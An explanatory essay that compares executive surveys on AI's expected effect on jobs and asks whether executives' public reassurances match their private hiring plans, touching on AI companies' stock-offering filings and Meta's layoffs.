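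Mercer's own announcement, *Investors Say Companies Combining Human and AI Capabilities Gain a Competitive Advantage*, doesn't mention the 99 percent figure. It reports that 65 percent of executives expected to retrain or redeploy 11 to 30 percent of their workforce within two years because of AI, and that 54 percent considered a talent shortage the biggest outside influence on their staffing plans. Many of these executives evidently expected to have too many people in some roles and too few in others.

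### The study behind the August headline

*90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, August 2026) reported that more than 90 percent of executives had seen no effect of AI on employment at their own companies. The finding comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research first circulated in February. It was another old result that received press coverage after executives had changed their tone.

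Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with three central banks and an Australian university that already ran regular business surveys, so their evidence is better than a typical executive poll's. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, for example, recruit people by telephone, confirm who they are and don't pay them. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who in one estimate made up as many as 80 percent of respondents. EY and Mercer both used online surveys run by outside firms, and their published notes on method don't explain how those firms checked who was answering.

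The 90 percent figure covers the previous three years, and 89 percent also reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. Executives expected larger effects by 2028. On average, they thought AI would raise productivity at their companies by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent. That drop in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries.

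The average combines a majority of companies that expected no change in employment with a minority that expected cuts. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* puts the majority at about 60 percent. Around 15 percent expected AI to reduce employment by less than 5 percent, around 5 percent expected a larger reduction, and about 5 percent expected a small increase.

According to *Firm data on AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, companies expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. In a company with 1,000 employees, the average reduction would be seven jobs, about five of them through reduced hiring. That matches the drop in hiring of young people in American payroll records.

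These executives know their own budgets, but many have little direct experience of AI. Their use averaged 1.5 hours a week. Yotzov and colleagues asked only about existing firms, so the forecast leaves out jobs at companies that don't exist yet and any jobs that higher incomes might create elsewhere.

### How the same executive could give all these answers

Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CEO Agenda 2026* (2026), based on a survey with the New York Stock Exchange, seems to contradict EY's survey. It found that the share of CEOs reducing junior roles had doubled since 2025. A third were shifting toward mid-level roles, and 45 percent were holding headcount flat, up from 31 percent.

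| Survey | When executives answered | Who answered | What they were asked about | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer | September–October 2025 | C-suite leaders | At least some headcount reduction | Next two years | 99% expect it |
| EY, first survey | November–December 2025 | 1,200 CEOs of large companies | A reduction in headcount | Apparently the coming year | 24% expect it |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025–January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 senior executives | AI's effect on employment at their own firm | Past three years | More than 90% saw none |
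| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025–January 2026 | The same executives | The size of the expected effect | Next three years | About 20% expect a fall; the average is −0.7% |
| EY, second survey | March–April 2026 | 1,200 CEOs of large companies | Reducing hiring in certain roles, as one of up to two answers | Next three years | 20% chose it |
| Oliver Wyman Forum | 2026 | CEOs | Reducing junior roles | Next one to two years | Twice the 2025 share |

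The same chief executive could truthfully give these surveys different answers. For example, she might run a company with 10,000 employees where AI hasn't yet changed the number of jobs, and plan to retrain 2,000 people, redesign many roles and leave 70 junior positions unfilled over the next three years, most of them in the first two. She would tell Yotzov and colleagues that AI had had no effect on employment so far and would reduce it by 0.7 percent. She would tell Mercer that she expected some reduction, and Oliver Wyman that she was reducing junior roles. In EY's second survey, she would probably choose retraining and redesign as her two answers, so she wouldn't be counted in the 20 percent.

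But this can't explain the whole gap between Mercer and the others. About 60 percent of the companies in Yotzov and colleagues' study expected no effect on employment in three years, while almost none of the executives Mercer surveyed expected to avoid a reduction in two years. Company size probably accounts for part of the difference. Yotzov and colleagues included small firms, many of which could reasonably expect to keep everyone, and found that executives at large firms expected bigger cuts. Some executives may also have rounded a very small effect down to zero.

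EY's first survey and the one by Yotzov and colleagues deserve more weight than Mercer's. They reached executives in different ways at almost the same time, and both found that between a fifth and a quarter expected AI to reduce employment. Mercer's result is useful mainly as evidence that hardly any executives would rule out any job losses.

Together, the surveys suggest that by early 2026 most executives privately expected AI to change employment only a little, with many of the losses falling on people they hadn't hired yet. Executives began saying much the same in public, but they usually leave out the effect on junior hiring. They may be honest when they tell current staff that AI will help them keep their jobs, but that doesn't reassure graduates looking for work.

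None of these surveys can show what executives thought after the change in tone. EY's second survey, the latest with a known date, ended in April, before Altman spoke in Sydney. Researchers would need to ask the same executives the same question again to find out whether private expectations changed along with the public message. The central-bank surveys are well suited to this because they cover the same companies regularly.

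### What a stock-offering document can reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to go public by mid-June, so they have had to describe their businesses to investors under stricter rules than those for podcast interviews. Before selling shares to the American public, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue if the statement misstates something important or omits a fact they needed to avoid being misled, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. The legal protection Congress gave companies' forecasts in 1995 doesn't cover initial public offerings.

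These rules make lawyers cautious, which limits how much the section on risks can reveal. A company has good reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of, because investors rarely sue over an unnecessary warning. If OpenAI warned there that its products might displace workers, it wouldn't be contradicting Altman, who said in Sydney that the danger "still may" be real. The risks listed must also be risks to investors. Mass unemployment would qualify if it could lead to new taxes on AI, stricter rules or customers buying fewer subscriptions because they have fewer employees, but a company has no general duty to forecast what will happen to other people's jobs.

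A company's description of its market can be more revealing, because it has to show where the money will come from. Suppose a company hopes to sell an assistant to 100 million office workers for $500 a year each, a market of $50 billion a year. If it counts those workers' salaries instead, at $50,000 each, the market is $5 trillion. The company could capture most of that $5 trillion only if its product replaced the workers who now earn it. An executive who gave investors the larger number while telling the public that AI is a helpful colleague would have to explain the contradiction.

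An AI company's plans for its own workforce are some evidence of whether it believes what its chief executive says in speeches. A company that expects to multiply its revenue without hiring many more people is more likely to believe that AI can replace office work. But it could also expect to grow that way because the same software can serve many more customers.

### What executives tell their own staff

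Employees often hear about AI from people who want them to use it. In EY's May report, an unnamed chief executive in the European car industry says leaders must keep telling employees that "AI is a tool for the craftsman, not a replacement for the craft." The executive was explaining how to carry out a large retraining program, a task the executive called more cultural than technical. The executive may well believe the message, but also has a practical reason to repeat it, since people are unlikely to help introduce a tool they expect to replace them.

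Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh quoted by Tangermann, gives a financial reason for such reassurance. He says that layoffs tied to AI make employees feel worse about the technology, and that their feelings about it are among the strongest predictors of whether a company using AI becomes more productive. He also found that share prices barely moved, on average, when companies announced such layoffs. If he is right, executives who boast about replacing people upset their remaining staff and gain little from investors.

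Mercer found that the share of employees concerned about losing their jobs because of AI rose from 28 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2026. Only 19 percent of heads of human resources said they considered AI's emotional effects when planning how to introduce digital tools.

Yotzov and colleagues also put the same questions to American employees, who on average expected AI to raise employment at their companies by 0.5 percent over three years, while executives across the four countries expected a fall of 0.7 percent. The difference is small, and the two groups don't cover the same countries, but it is consistent with bosses being more hopeful in front of their staff than in an anonymous survey. It could also mean that employees hadn't seen the hiring plans.

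A worker can be afraid of losing her job and still expect her company to grow, so Mercer's result and this one don't conflict.

### Meta in public and in private

In a single year, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, oversaw a large round of layoffs, made a public claim about AI and jobs, and made an internal remark that leaked. Meta began cutting about 8,000 jobs in May. 凤凰网科技 reports that Zuckerberg later told the magazine Complex that, in theory, there should be more jobs if companies focus on making people more productive faster than they automate their work.

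Even if companies met that condition, demand would have to grow enough to keep everyone busy, as in Huang's argument about software engineers. Zuckerberg was also talking about companies in general and didn't promise that Meta would employ more people.

The layoffs don't prove that he was insincere. 凤凰网科技 groups them with cuts that companies made while moving more money into AI, and reports that Meta was also removing layers of management. AI may have taken over some of the departing employees' tasks, or Meta may have preferred to spend the money on something else.

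Meta has recorded its employees to train AI, according to Gizmodo, which is harder to reconcile with the public claim. Zuckerberg's own standard is that companies should put more effort into helping people than into automating what they do, and this project appears to do the reverse. It could be innocent if the trained models become assistants for the people Meta recorded. That will depend on what Meta does with those teams after the models work.

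The leaked audio is less informative than its secrecy suggests. Zuckerberg's reported remark about "really smart people" explains why Meta would choose its employees as teachers but doesn't address whether they will keep their jobs. If he was speaking to the people Meta was recording, he also had an obvious reason to flatter them. Whoever leaked the recording also chose which part to release.

Meta's employees can also read what Zuckerberg says in public. Tangermann reports that the company has struggled to restore morale since the layoffs, so Zuckerberg may have meant the hopeful remark about the future of jobs in his Complex interview partly for the employees who stayed.
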